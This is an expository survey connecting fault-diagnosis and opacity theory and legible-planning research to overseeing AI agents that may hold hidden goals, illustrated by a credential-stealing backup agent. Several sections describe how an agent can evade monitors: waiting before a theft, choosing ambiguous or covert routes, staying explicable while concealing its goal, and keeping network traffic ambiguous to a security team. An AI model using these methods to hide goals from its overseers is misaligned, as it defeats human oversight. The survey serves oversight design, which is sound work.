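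Observers can also reason about one another's verdicts without sending estimates. Takai and Yamamoto describe a second plant in which this never works, however many layers of reasoning the observers use. In that plant, a job must undergo either both of two operations or neither, and each observer sees only one of them. Whether or not an observer sees its operation happen, it can't tell whether the other one took place.

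In *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, Tripakis and Rudie compare what observers can establish alone with what a central party could establish from all their logs. In their example, good behaviour alternates between two events, and bad behaviour adds extra copies of the second. If the events were approvals and transfers, one monitor would count the approvals and another the transfers. Neither could tell alone whether there were too many transfers, but anyone with both totals could.

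Tripakis and Rudie report that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a central party can always tell good behaviour from bad using the combined logs. The stricter condition, that at least one observer can always tell alone, is decidable. For n observers, the check takes time proportional to p^(n+2) × m^(n+1), where p and m are the numbers of states in the automata for all behaviour and for good behaviour. This time is polynomial for any fixed number of observers, but each additional observer multiplies the bound by pm.

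The undecidable case arises because the central party receives each log whole, without knowing how entries from different logs interleave. If the monitors share a reliable clock, the company can merge their logs in the right order and use the twin plant to check diagnosability on the merged log. For an overseer with several partial records of an agent's activity, accurate timestamps may help more than a cleverer way of combining verdicts.

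### Detecting what someone else has learned

The fault can also be a change in what another party knows. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Better Late than Never*, consider a system with a user and an intruder who observe different events. A leak occurs when the intruder becomes certain that the system has visited a secret state. The system is epistemically K-diagnosable if the user always becomes certain of the leak within K events.

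In their worked example, the user sees more kinds of event than the intruder but can't tell some events the intruder can see from others the intruder can't. Two events after a leak, the user's observations still fit a run in which the intruder has seen nothing. The third event rules that run out, so the system is epistemically 3-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable. The count starts at the leak, so the system meets the definition even if the intruder takes a long time to work out the secret and the user learns of the leak long after the visit to the secret state.

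Ordinary diagnosability is the special case in which the intruder sees everything and the secret is that a fault has occurred, so the secret leaks as soon as the fault occurs. The general test takes more computation because its automaton has to track the intruder's state estimate as well as the system's state, and there can be exponentially many estimates. The test then compares two copies of this larger automaton, as in the twin plant construction.

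Cui and colleagues write about the security of industrial and other physical systems, but their definition also applies to an overseer who tests AI agents. If the secret is that the current run is a test, high-order opacity would keep the overseer from ever finding out that the agent had recognised the test. Epistemic diagnosability, with the agent as the intruder and the overseer as the user, would guarantee that the overseer finds out within K events. The agent's behaviour before those K events would then still count as evidence of what it does when it isn't sure that it is in a test.

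However, the definition assumes the intruder draws every conclusion that its observations support. A real agent might overlook the clue, in which case the overseer would discard good evidence. The agent might also strongly suspect a test without being certain, and the definition wouldn't count this as a leak.

### From faults to goals

Diagnosability measures the overseer's delay from the moment a fault happens, but a goal need not begin with any event in the run. For the base backup agent, we can treat starting in b0 as the fault. The overseer is then certain of the hidden goal four events later, when the credentials leave. This works only because the agent always acts on its goal in the first round.

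Every theft by the patient agent is diagnosable with a delay of two events, but the agent's goal isn't diagnosable. The agent can wait any number of rounds before stealing, and if it waits for ever, it produces the same log as an authorised agent. An overseer could therefore truthfully report that no theft can escape detection and still be unable to tell which agents would steal given the right opportunity. Detection may be enough for an overseer who only wants to respond to thefts, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to give the agent access to something more valuable.

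Researchers have broadened the definition of a fault since 1995. Cui and colleagues list versions in which a fault is a visit to a state, a forbidden sequence of events or a violation of a formula in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every transfer follows an approval". Takai and Yamamoto specify the normal runs and count any departure from them as a failure. These definitions can capture a goal that shows only in a combination of harmless steps, such as reading a password file in one task and emailing a stranger in the next. But they all depend on a difference in behaviour, so if an agent with a hidden goal has so far done only what an authorised agent would do, no fault has occurred under any of them.

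An agent can also drop a goal, whereas a fault that has occurred stays in the run's history. The closest match in control theory is the study of intermittent faults, which can appear and then be repaired. Lafortune and colleagues note that one would ideally detect each occurrence of such a fault before its repair. An agent that obeys a planted instruction for one round and then returns to its authorised work presents the same problem. A diagnosis one round later can help an investigator find the planted file, but it comes too late to stop the agent from pursuing the hidden goal.

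The engineers' models also contain knowledge that an overseer of AI agents usually lacks. Sampath and co-authors put considerable effort into modelling how each component behaves after it fails, for instance how a stuck valve changes the flow reading. An overseer has no list of an agent's possible goals to match an engineer's list of the ways a valve can stick. Their definition of diagnosability covers the worst run in the model, so it would hold even against an agent that deliberately chose the hardest theft to detect, provided the model included that theft.

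## Predicting an intention before it is carried out

An overseer whose log records destinations always learns of the backup agent's theft, but only as the credentials leave the company. To prevent the theft, the overseer would have to predict it. Yang and Yin study when an observer can make such predictions. They call a system pre-opaque if an observer can never be certain, a given number of steps ahead, that the system will visit a secret state.

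The robot's target is state 9, and it takes a longer route to hide its planned attack. The outsider sees the moves o1, o2 and o3 but not u1 or u2.

```
short route:  0 -o1-> 3 -o2-> 6 -o3-> 9
long route:   0 -u2-> 2 -o2-> 5 -o1-> 8 -o2-> 11 -o3-> 9
cover route:  0 -u1-> 1 -o2-> 4 -o1-> 7 -o2-> 10
```

If the robot takes the short route, the outsider can infer from the first move that it will reach state 9 in two more steps, which leaves time to set up a defence. The long route takes five steps instead of three, but the outsider can't be sure of the attack until the robot arrives. After four steps the log contains "o2, o1, o2", and the robot could equally be in state 10, from which it doesn't have to attack.

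The robot can always hide its attack by taking the long route, but the system is not 2-step pre-opaque, because pre-opacity must hold on every run and the short route reveals the attack. As with ordinary opacity, a failure of pre-opacity gives an overseer little assurance, because a careful agent can choose a run that hides its intention.

### Knowing when and knowing whether

An overseer who wants to record a transfer as it happens needs to know the exact step at which it will occur, while one who wants to halt the agent only needs to know that the transfer is coming. Yang and Yin define a form of pre-opacity for each case.

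K-step instant pre-opacity concerns the exact step:

```
for every run s and every n ≥ K,
there are a run s' with P(s') = P(s) and a continuation t of n events
such that s't ends in a non-secret state
```

K-step trajectory pre-opacity drops the need to name the step:

```
for every run s and every n ≥ K,
there are a run s' with P(s') = P(s) and a continuation t of n events
such that s't visits no secret state from K events after s' onward
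```

In both definitions the observer predicts at the start and immediately after each log entry, so s and s' are either empty or end in a visible event. Every event counts as a step, whether or not the log shows it. Other authors count log entries instead, as Yin notes in the 2026 overview. K sets how many steps of warning count as a leak, so in a 2-step pre-opaque system the observer may still foresee a secret visit one step ahead.

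Trajectory pre-opacity implies instant pre-opacity for the same K. For any run s and any n ≥ K, the trajectory definition guarantees a run s' with the same log and a continuation t of n events that visits no secret state from the Kth event onward. Because n ≥ K, s't ends in a non-secret state, which satisfies the instant definition.

A system can be instant pre-opaque without being trajectory pre-opaque. Yang and Yin give an example with two possible runs, one of which visits a secret state at its second step and the other at its fourth. At the start, the observer knows that the system will visit a secret state, but can't be certain of the step, because the system may be on the second run at step two and on the first at step four. The system is therefore instant pre-opaque for every K but not 2-step trajectory pre-opaque.

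An observer can sometimes predict that a system will enter a secret state without ever being able to tell that it is currently in one. In another example, the first event always leads to a secret state, which the system may then leave invisibly. The observer knows beforehand that the system will enter the secret state. Once the event appears in the log, however, the observer can't tell whether the system is still there or has already left, so the system is current-state opaque.

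### Finding the states of no return

To test for either form, the overseer first ignores the log and finds the states from which a visit to a secret state is inevitable, then checks whether any state estimate contains only those states.

For instant pre-opacity, Yang and Yin call a state an n-step indicator state if every continuation of n events from it ends in a secret state. The secret states are the 0-step indicators, and a state is an (n + 1)-step indicator if all its possible next states are n-step indicators. The system is K-step instant pre-opaque exactly when, for every n ≥ K, every estimate contains at least one state that is not an n-step indicator.

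For trajectory pre-opacity, the overseer looks for non-indicator states, from which the system can run forever without entering a secret state. The overseer finds them by deleting the secret states from the diagram and keeping every state that can still reach a cycle. The system is K-step trajectory pre-opaque exactly when every estimate contains a state from which the system can reach a non-indicator state in K steps.

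For the backup agent, let b4 be the only secret state. Then b3, b2, b1 and b0 are indicators for one, two, three and four steps respectively, and there are no five-step indicators because no state leads to b0. The non-indicator states are all the a-states and b5 to b7.

| Log so far | Estimate just after the last entry | Steps to the transfer if the goal is hidden | State that prevents certainty |
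|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | a0, b0 | 4 | a0 |
| read | a1, b1 | 3 | a1 |
| read, compress | a2, b3 | 1 | a2 |

The second estimate omits b2 because the observer makes the prediction before any further invisible event. After the next entry, the overseer knows either that the agent is authorised or that the credentials have gone. The agent is therefore 1-step pre-opaque in both senses, even though the theft is diagnosable. From b0 onward the theft is inevitable, but the overseer never foresees it. Logging the credential step would change this result.

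Testing whether an act is foreseeable requires marking the act as secret, not the goal behind it. If all the b-states were secret, an overseer who had seen "send outside" would be certain that the agent would be in a secret state at every later step. Pre-opacity would then fail for every K, but only because of a prediction made after the theft.

A similar problem arises with repeated acts, because pre-opacity covers every secret visit and not just the first. Suppose the hidden agent always came back in the second round to steal customer records. The first "send outside" would let the overseer foresee the second theft, so the system would no longer be pre-opaque, even though the overseer still could not foresee the first theft.

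### How far ahead to look

The instant test places no upper limit on n, so the first certain prediction can be for a step far in the future. Yang and Yin illustrate this with a system that produces no log entries. From its starting state, it enters one of three cycles, with two, three and five states, and each cycle contains one secret state. The observer doesn't know which cycle the system has entered. The secret states recur every two, three and five steps respectively, so they coincide only at multiples of 30. At the start, the observer can be certain that the system will be in a secret state at step 30, but not at any earlier step.

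The system has only 11 states. Adding a cycle of seven would move the first certain prediction to step 210. Adding a cycle of eleven as well would move it to step 2,310, and the system would still have only 29 states. Each new cycle adds its length to the number of states but multiplies how far ahead the observer has to look.

However, the overseer only needs to check 2^|X| consecutive values of n, starting from K. From a given estimate, the states the system could be in after exactly i steps form a subset of its |X| states. There are only 2^|X| such subsets, so as i increases they must eventually repeat, and from then on they cycle. If every event is visible, the overseer only needs to check n = K, because an observer who foresees a visit further off can wait until it is K steps away. The trajectory test avoids this search by looking for cycles, but it still requires the full list of state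 estimates. Both forms of pre-opacity are PSPACE-hard to check, like ordinary opacity.

### Which guarantee an overseer needs

Control theorists were studying fault predictability years before pre-opacity. It requires that an observer can foresee every fault with certainty. Cui and colleagues (2025) express this with two numbers, K and M. The observer must be able to predict any fault K steps ahead, which prevents missed alarms, and a fault must follow within M steps of every alarm, which prevents false ones. Faults are permanent in this definition, so for the backup agent every state from b4 onward counts as faulty.

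The backup agent fails for K = 1, whatever M is. After "read, compress", the overseer must decide whether to raise an alarm. If the agent is in b3 and the overseer stays silent, the agent sends the credentials out at the next step. If the agent is in a2, no fault will ever follow. An overseer that always raised the alarm at this point would accuse every honest agent during its first backup.

Yang and Yin point out that pre-opacity and fault predictability are not simple opposites. A system is pre-opaque if the observer can foresee no secret visit, whereas it lacks fault predictability if there is even one fault that the observer can't foresee. The robot's system has neither property, since the outsider can foresee an attack by the short route but not by the long one.

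An overseer who needs to prevent harm should ask for fault predictability, with K at least equal to the number of steps it takes to halt the agent. This guarantee covers the route a deceptive agent would choose. It also implies diagnosability if the agent keeps producing log entries, because an overseer who is certain that a fault will occur within M steps can wait for M more entries and then be certain that it has occurred. If the damage is easy to undo, for instance by cancelling stolen credentials before anyone uses them, diagnosability alone may be enough.

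Fault predictability is also easier to check. Cui and colleagues note that existing methods take polynomial time. These methods search for a log that fits two states, one from which a fault can occur at the next step and one from which the system can avoid faults forever. For the backup agent, the log "read, compress" fits such a pair, b3 and a2.

### Secret sequences and imprecise measurements

An intention may involve a series of actions, none of which is secret alone. Yang and Yin describe a person in a factory with two secret tasks: going from the warehouse to workshop 1, and going from the warehouse to workshop 2 and then to workshop 3. When a sensor detects the person entering workshop 2, the building's monitor can infer that they came through workshop 1 and will go on to workshop 3. From this one reading, the monitor can tell that the first task is already complete and predict the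 end of the second task one step ahead.

To test for secrets of this kind, one runs the system's automaton alongside a second automaton that tracks how much of the sequence has occurred. The combined states in which the sequence is complete become the secret states, and the ordinary tests apply.

The observer may also see measurements instead of a list of events. *Abstraction-Based Verification of Approximate Pre-Opacity for Control Systems* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends instant pre-opacity to systems with continuously varying states. The observer can't distinguish two readings that differ by δ or less, so a cover run only needs to match the real run to within δ.

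In their first example, one run gives the readings 1.1, 2.3, 3.1 and 4.2, and another gives 1.2, 2.1, 2.9 and 4.0. The first run is in a secret state at the third reading and the second run at the fourth. An observer with a perfect sensor can tell the runs apart at once. With δ = 0.2 the runs look identical. The observer can still infer that the run will visit a secret state, because both runs do, but can't predict at which reading. An overseer of an AI agent would face the same difficulty if a monitoring program rated each action for suspiciousness and small differences in the ratings were not meaningful.

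A continuous system has infinitely many states, so nobody can list its state estimates. Hou and colleagues build a finite model whose readings stay within some distance ε of the real system's. If the finite model is pre-opaque for an observer with precision δ, the real system is pre-opaque for one with precision δ + 2ε. One ε accounts for matching the real run to a run in the model, and the other for matching the model's cover run back to a real one. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the guarantee holds for a precision of 0.4. Their method for building such models assumes a form of stability, roughly that runs stay close if they start close together and receive similar inputs.

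This result helps someone who wants to keep an intention hidden. It is less useful to an overseer, because the real system may be pre-opaque even if the finite model is not.

### Controllers that depend on their own future

If a system lacks the property that its designer wants, the designer can add a controller that blocks certain events. Cui and colleagues give a general method for properties that involve prediction. For each run that fits the log, they list whether the system will certainly be in a critical state (Y), will certainly not be (N) or might be (U), now and at each future step up to a fixed horizon. With a horizon of two steps, the backup agent's log "read, compress" gives these lists:

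```
if the agent is in a2:  (N, N, N)
if the agent is in b3:  (N, Y, N)
```

The observer can predict a secret visit only if some position holds a Y in every list, and no position does here. Fault predictability is a different test on the same lists. Designers can also write tests for several critical regions at once. One such test requires that whenever the system might enter one region, it might instead enter any of the others at the same step, so an observer could know that an attack was coming but not where.

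The controller is hard to design because the lists depend on which events it will block later, which the designer hasn't yet decided. Cui and colleagues therefore attach a guessed list to every state and check the guesses one step at a time. For example, if the guess at one state is that a critical visit is certain in three steps, the guess at every possible next state must be that it is certain in two. Their algorithm generates the possible combinations of guesses and blocking decisions, then repeatedly deletes those that lead to a contradiction or violate the requirement. It finds a controller whenever one exists, and no other valid controller allows all the same behaviour and more.

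There may still be no single best solution. In their running example, an observer who sees a certain log entry knows that the system will enter its secret state at the next step. The designer can block the runs that produce this entry, leaving only ways to reach the secret state that the observer cannot predict. Or the designer can block a different pair of events, which stops the system from ever reaching the secret state. Each solution allows some behaviour that the other forbids.

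An overseer could use the method with fault predictability as the requirement. The controller might then forbid innocent behaviour that resembles the early stages of a theft, or make the theft impossible. But the computation required grows quickly. For a system with n states and a horizon of H steps, the algorithm may have to process (1 + 3^H)^n sets of guesses, or a trillion for the twelve-state backup agent with a horizon of two. The horizon also has to be finite, so the method suits an agent with a short task better than one that can wait indefinitely for an opportunity.

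### Whether an intention has to be inevitable

In all these definitions, the observer succeeds only if it becomes certain that the system can't avoid the secret act. Yang and Yin describe the predictor's task in trajectory pre-opacity as identifying the "inevitability" of a secret visit. By this standard, an agent that can still avoid the act has not revealed an intention to carry it out.

Suppose the backup agent, after taking the credentials and compressing the files, can either send the credentials outside or delete them and carry on as normal. If the log records every event, the overseer knows that the agent is in b3, holding stolen credentials and one step away from sending them outside. But the agent could still delete them, so the overseer can't predict the transfer in the required sense. The agent is therefore 1-step pre-opaque even with a complete log.

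This differs from the ordinary sense of intention, in which someone can intend to do something and still not do it. Someone who has bought a train ticket for tomorrow intends to travel, although they could still stay at home. An agent that would call off a theft if it noticed a new monitor still intends to steal, and it is the sort of agent an overseer would want to identify.

An outcome can also be inevitable without anyone intending it. If the company's disk is nearly full, every backup may overwrite the oldest archive. If the overwriting is marked as the secret act, an honest agent would count as having an "intention" to destroy that archive from the moment it started, even if it did not know how full the disk was.

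Inevitability is better suited to the narrower question of whether the act will happen unless someone intervenes. This condition is needed because the observer in these models is passive. If an overseer foresees a theft and stops the agent, the prediction turns out to be false, and a model that included the overseer's response would no longer count the theft as inevitable.

One way to bring the theory closer to ordinary intentions is to build the agent's resolve into the model. The original backup diagram already does this. Every path from b0 leads to the theft because the diagram shows only what an agent with the hidden goal would do. A diagram of everything the agent could do would also include paths where it stops, deletes the credentials or asks for instructions at almost any point, and hardly anything would be inevitable. The layout of a building with one-way doors can itself close off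 a robot's alternatives. But when an AI agent has general-purpose tools, most of the certainty has to come from the modeller's assumptions about how an agent with a given goal behaves, and the prediction is only as reliable as those assumptions.

The overseer could instead raise an alarm as soon as the theft becomes possible, accepting false alarms to avoid missing a theft. That may be sensible when the response causes little disruption, such as pausing the agent until a person approves the next step. With the original log, however, the overseer would pause every new agent during its first backup.

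A middle course is to use probabilities, and Yang and Yin name a probabilistic version of pre-opacity as future work. If agents that take credentials nearly always go on to send them, an overseer has good reason to act at b3 without being certain. To estimate this probability, the overseer needs to know how an agent with a particular goal would choose among its available actions.

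## Plans that reveal a goal and plans that hide it

To predict what an agent will do next, an overseer needs some account of how agents choose their actions. Robotics researchers usually assume that an agent takes the most efficient route to its goal, or nearly the most efficient. An observer can use the same assumption to guess the goal from the route. A robot can therefore choose a route that makes its goal easy or hard to guess.

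Suppose a robot's hand can reach for a red object on the left or a green one on the right. If the hand moves straight towards the green object, it does what anyone who knew the goal would expect, but at first it could as easily be reaching for the red one. If it swings out to the right first, the movement is less expected, but an observer can tell much sooner which object it is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call the straight movement predictable and the curved one legible. Predictability concerns inferring actions from a known goal, while legibility concerns inferring an unknown goal from actions. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) had introduced the distinction in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* because other researchers often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability, even though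 the two can conflict.

To put a number on legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa give the observer a probability for each goal G. In simplified form, it is:

```
P(G | movement so far) is proportional to P(G) × exp(−extra cost for G)

extra cost for G = cost of the movement so far
                 + cheapest cost of getting from here to G
                 − cheapest cost of getting from the start to G
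```

The extra effort for a possible goal G is the effort the robot has wasted if G is its goal. The swing to the right wastes a little effort if the robot's goal is the green object and a lot if its goal is the red one, so the swing makes green more probable.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in tests with inexperienced users that exaggerating a robot's movements made them significantly more legible, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the movements confused people, who became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

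### Explicable, predictable and legible plans

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three properties of plans, using a robot that crosses a grid and can't move backwards.

A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect. On the grid, the explicable plan goes straight to the goal. The robot may prefer a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, but an observer who doesn't know about the arm would find the detour strange.

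A plan is predictable if an observer who knows the goal can tell which actions come next. In one version of the grid, several routes are equally short, so all of them are explicable. One of them is also predictable, because its first move leaves only one way to finish, while the others leave two. The detour around the wall is predictable too, even though it isn't explicable, because an observer can see how it will end once the robot has started on it.

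A plan is legible if it narrows down the possible goals. In a grid example with three possible goals, the first move of the legible plan is enough to show the robot's goal. On another route, all three goals remain likely for the first few moves.

Not everyone uses these words this way. Dragan and Srinivasa use "predictable" for behavior that matches the observer's expectations, which is closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call "explicable". Some researchers call legible plans "transparent", and others use "plan legibility" to mean predictability. The terms "goal legibility" and "plan predictability" avoid most of the confusion.

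Only goal legibility helps an overseer who doesn't know the agent's goal. Explicability and predictability assume a goal, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that it may be the wrong one, since an agent can achieve the expected goal on the way to a different one. If the log omits destinations, a backup agent that steals credentials is perfectly explicable and predictable to an overseer who assumes it is an ordinary backup agent.

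### Counting the goals that remain possible

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) defines legible and ambiguous plans without probabilities. It describes the world with a list of facts, such as "block A is on block B", and a state specifies whether each fact is true or false. Each action has preconditions and makes some facts true and others false. There are n candidate goals, each a set of facts that must hold, and one of them is the agent's true goal.

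The observer knows all of this except which goal is the true one. It doesn't see the agent's actions, but receives one token for each. An observation function determines the token from the action and the resulting state, and different actions can produce the same token. The observer's initial state estimate contains every state that would have looked the same at the beginning. It updates this estimate after each token by the rule from discrete-event systems theory, without the step for unobservable events, because here every action produces a token.

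A goal remains possible if at least one state in the final estimate satisfies it. The two kinds of plan are then:

```
k-ambiguous: the plan achieves the true goal and at least k goals remain possible
j-legible:   the plan achieves the true goal and at most j goals remain possible
```

Both k and j lie between 1 and n (the preprint misprints this as 1 ≥ k ≥ n). A 1-legible plan leaves only the true goal possible. A plan is covert if it is k-ambiguous for some k of at least 2.

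Suppose the backup agent's "read" and "take credentials" actions both appear in the log as "file access", and both kinds of transfer appear as "send". The theft then produces "file access, file access, compress, send". In the original diagram, an authorised agent reads only once before compressing, so the log fits only the theft and the plan is 1-legible. If an authorised agent may read a second file before compressing, the log fits both goals and the theft is 2-ambiguous.

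These definitions apply only once the plan is complete. Kulkarni and colleagues motivate legibility with a robot that assembles either chairs or tables and can make its goal clear early by picking up a chair's seat before its legs. But their definition of a j-legible plan doesn't take this order into account, because the observer has seen the seat, the back and the legs by the time the chair is finished. An overseer who wants to stop an agent partway needs a plan that is legible early on.

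Kulkarni and colleagues tested their planner on small standard problems with five candidate goals. It searched for plans that kept all five goals possible and for plans that kept at most three possible.

| Problem set | Average tokens, all five goals possible | Average tokens, at most three possible | Average search time, all five possible | Average search time, at most three possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
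| Stacking blocks | 9.3 | 6.9 | 32 s | 204 s |
| Moving goods into storage | 7.8 | 5.3 | 38 s | 14 s |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 6.9 | 6.8 | 56 s | 383 s |

The ambiguous plans were longer because they included actions that served only to confuse the observer. In one example with three candidate goals, the shortest plan for putting block A on block B took six actions. A plan that kept all three goals possible took twelve, and one that ruled out a goal took eight. Legible plans took longer to find in two of the three problem sets, and the planner found none for three of the 15 block problems and one of the ten room problems. However, it ran only the first stage of an otherwise exhaustive search, so legible plans may have existed for those problems.

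An agent can also hide its goal by changing what the observer sees. Kulkarni and colleagues had a real robot add sugar to a cup without letting a person know whether it was sugar or salt. The robot asked the person to stir something, then used an unlabelled container while the person was distracted, so the person could tell only that it had added some ingredient. In the legible version, the robot asked the person to pass the sugar and then used the labelled container. An overseer of an AI agent should therefore check whether any of the agent's actions can affect the log, and include those effects in the observation map.

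For plan predictability, the observer knows the goal, and the framework counts plans instead of goals. An m-similar plan produces tokens that fit at least m plans, no two of which differ by more than a set amount. The observer may not know which one the agent is following, but can still anticipate much of what it will do. An ℓ-diverse plan makes the agent's actions harder to anticipate, because its tokens fit at least ℓ plans that all differ from each other by at least a set amount. One measure of difference is the share of actions that two plans don't have in common. If they use five different actions in total and share three, they differ by 0.4.

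### Why the planning problem is hard

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required may grow exponentially with the number of facts. With F facts there are 2^F states and 2^(2^F) possible estimates. Twenty facts give about a million states, and the number of possible estimates has more than 300,000 digits.

Exponential memory is enough. If a plan returns to the same state with the same estimate, the planner can cut the steps in between without changing the result, so it never needs a plan much longer than the number of estimates. A program can guess such a plan one action at a time while storing only the current state, the current estimate and a step counter, which together take roughly 2^F bits. By Savitch's theorem, a program that doesn't guess also needs only exponential memory, as in the proof for opacity.

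Kulkarni and colleagues show that no problem in the class is harder by starting from planning without observations, which other researchers had already shown to be EXPSPACE-complete. In that problem, an agent doesn't know its starting state and receives no information, so it must find one sequence of actions that works from every possible start. Like a planner that has to consider an observer, it must keep track of a set of possible states. Checking opacity needs only polynomial memory because its input lists every state, whereas in these planning problems a short list of facts stands for exponentially many states.

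The proof treats both kinds of plan together, but if the agent knows its own starting state, ambiguous plans should be easier to find than plans that reveal the goal. To keep k goals possible, the agent needs only its own run and at most k − 1 others that produce the same tokens, and it can build these side by side in polynomial memory. To rule a goal out, it has to consider every run that produces the same tokens, so it needs the whole estimate. An overseer therefore shouldn't take the EXPSPACE result to mean that ambiguous plans are hard to find. The planner in the experiments did track estimates, and it still found its ambiguous plans in about a minute or less on average.

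### What legibility costs

Counting goals treats a far-fetched explanation of the log the same as an obvious one. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, weight the goals by how efficient the observed actions would be for each. For a goal g, they calculate:

```
R = cost of the cheapest plan for g
    / cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observed actions

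P(observed actions | g) is proportional to exp(R / τ)
```

R is 1 if the actions belong to an optimal plan for g, and falls as they become more wasteful. The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly the observer expects efficiency.

Suppose an observer considers two goals equally probable. The observed actions are part of a shortest plan for the first goal, so that goal's ratio is 1. The shortest plan for the second goal has four actions, but the shortest one that includes the observed actions has five, so its ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are exp(10) and exp(8), about 22,026 and 2,981, which gives the first goal a probability of about 88%. At a temperature of 1, the same actions would give it a probability of only 55%.

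The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the first goal were hidden and the overseer had initially considered it 1% likely, the same evidence at a temperature of 0.1 would raise that probability to only about 7%.

Because R is a ratio, a detour counts for less in a long task. If the second goal normally took 40 actions, and 41 when the plan had to include the observed ones, the first goal's probability would be only 56%. Dragan and Srinivasa use the difference in cost, so with a cost of 1 per action, one wasted action would make the first goal's probability 73% in either case. An overseer who uses the ratio could miss a small theft during a long task.

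Persiani and Hellström's planner generates up to 200 plans for the true goal and chooses the one with the best average legibility score across its steps. It can also penalize longer plans. The score has to reflect the observer's model of the world, which may differ from the robot's. In their example, a rescue robot moves through a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The legible route crosses some obstacles, because going around them would suggest to the commander that the robot was heading for a different room.

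They compared legible plans with the cheapest plans in nine planning domains. These are some of the results for an observer who saw every action, with no penalty for length:

| Domain | Legibility (cheapest plan = 1) | Length (cheapest plan = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 |
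| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In logistics and block stacking, the agent could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. In intrusion detection, no plan was more legible than the most efficient one. Across all domains and levels of missing information, legibility rose by 54% on average and plans became about twice as long. With a small penalty for length, legibility rose by 16% and plans became 36% longer. A larger penalty removed nearly all of both increases. A company that wants its agents to work legibly would have to find out how much less efficient this makes them on its own tasks.

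### Observers who see only part of a plan

If the observer sees only some of the agent's steps, a legible agent has to make sure that the steps that reveal its goal are visible. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) studies an agent that knows what the observer can see and tracks how the observer's beliefs change. The observer assumes that the agent usually takes a short route.

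One of their mazes has three possible goals and a single visible row. When the goal is on the left, the legible agent goes to the leftmost visible cell and, to make the observer more confident, returns to it several times before moving on. This raised the cost of movement from 0.13 to 0.15. For the middle goal, the cost rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

An agent that aims to be explicable instead crosses the visible row in the middle, which makes sense for any of the three goals. Its behaviour looks normal but reveals little about where it is going. An agent with a hidden goal would have good reason to behave this way, so an overseer who checks only for strange behaviour may miss it.

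An agent can also be predictable without being understood. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent only for predictable actions, it found a place where it could choose "down" forever. The observer predicted every action correctly while placing the agent in the wrong part of the maze. Adding a penalty for each step solved the problem.

The method also allows the goal to change during a run, as happens when an agent obeys a planted instruction. Deciding whether the agent can reach a given score is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed and the reward is not too hard to compute.

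An agent may want only some of the observers watching it to know its goal. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) plan routes past friendly and hostile observers who each see a different area. They score a route by the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on early moments. In one test, a straight route scored 0.438 for both a friendly and a hostile observer. A better route passed through the friendly observer's area and avoided the hostile one's entirely, scoring 0.540 for the friendly observer and 0 for the hostile one. When a hostile observer could see everything a friendly one could, misleading the hostile observer also made the route less legible to the friendly one.

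A plan can therefore be legible to one observer and covert to another. An AI agent might write clear progress reports for its manager while keeping its network traffic ambiguous to the security team. The manager's confidence would be weak evidence that the security team could identify the agent's goal.

### When a covert plan exists

A covert plan needs only one secret run that looks the same to the observer as some non-secret run. This condition is called weak opacity when the observer sees events. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines a version called existential opacity for an observer who sees something about each state, such as which area a robot is in.

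Their example has four states. The observer can't distinguish q1 from q3 or q2 from q4, and the secret is a visit to q2. The system isn't opaque, because the path q1, q2, q4 reveals the visit. No other path produces the same observations. But the agent can hide the visit by waiting in q1 for one step before entering q2, because that path looks the same to the observer as q1, q3, q4.

Huang and colleagues prove that the agent can hide a secret path if and only if the system is existentially opaque, so an overseer has to rule out existential opacity. If the system has at least one secret path, opacity implies existential opacity, but existential opacity does not imply opacity.

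A plan also has to stay hidden throughout. In a second example, the agent starts in q2 and the secret state is q4. The agent can reach q4 when the observer can't tell q4 from q2, but only after an earlier visit to q4 that the observer could identify with certainty. To find such cases, Huang and colleagues record the state estimate alongside the agent's actual state, delete every combination in which the estimate contains only secret states, and check whether the agent can still reach a secret state.

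This method can require exponentially many estimates. An overseer who only needs to know whether any covered visit exists can instead search pairs of states, as in the twin plant test for diagnosability. If no reachable pair combines a secret state with a non-secret one, the overseer can detect every visit to a secret state as it happens.

### What the observer knows about the agent's choices

A cover run protects an agent only if the observer thinks the agent might have followed it. This depends on what the observer knows about the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

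Suppose, as before, that an authorised backup agent is allowed to read a second file, so "file access, file access, compress, send" fits both goals. If the overseer also knows that authorised agents in practice always read just one file, it can infer the theft from the log. But if the overseer is wrong about this and an authorised agent occasionally reads two files, it will accuse an honest agent.

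An observer with a copy of the agent's planner can run it with each candidate goal and compare the results with the log. If only one goal produces the log, the observer has identified the goal, even if the log is k-ambiguous. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan private if it leaves several goals possible, and secure if it also withstands this test. A secure planner has to produce the same observations whichever candidate goal it receives.

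Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their method for producing ambiguous plans relies on the observer having no access to the planning process. They suggest adding random noise to the planner's search, which would stop the observer from reproducing the exact plan. But an observer who could rerun the planner many times would still learn how often each goal leads to the observed log. The noise hides the goal well only if other goals lead to the same log reasonably often.

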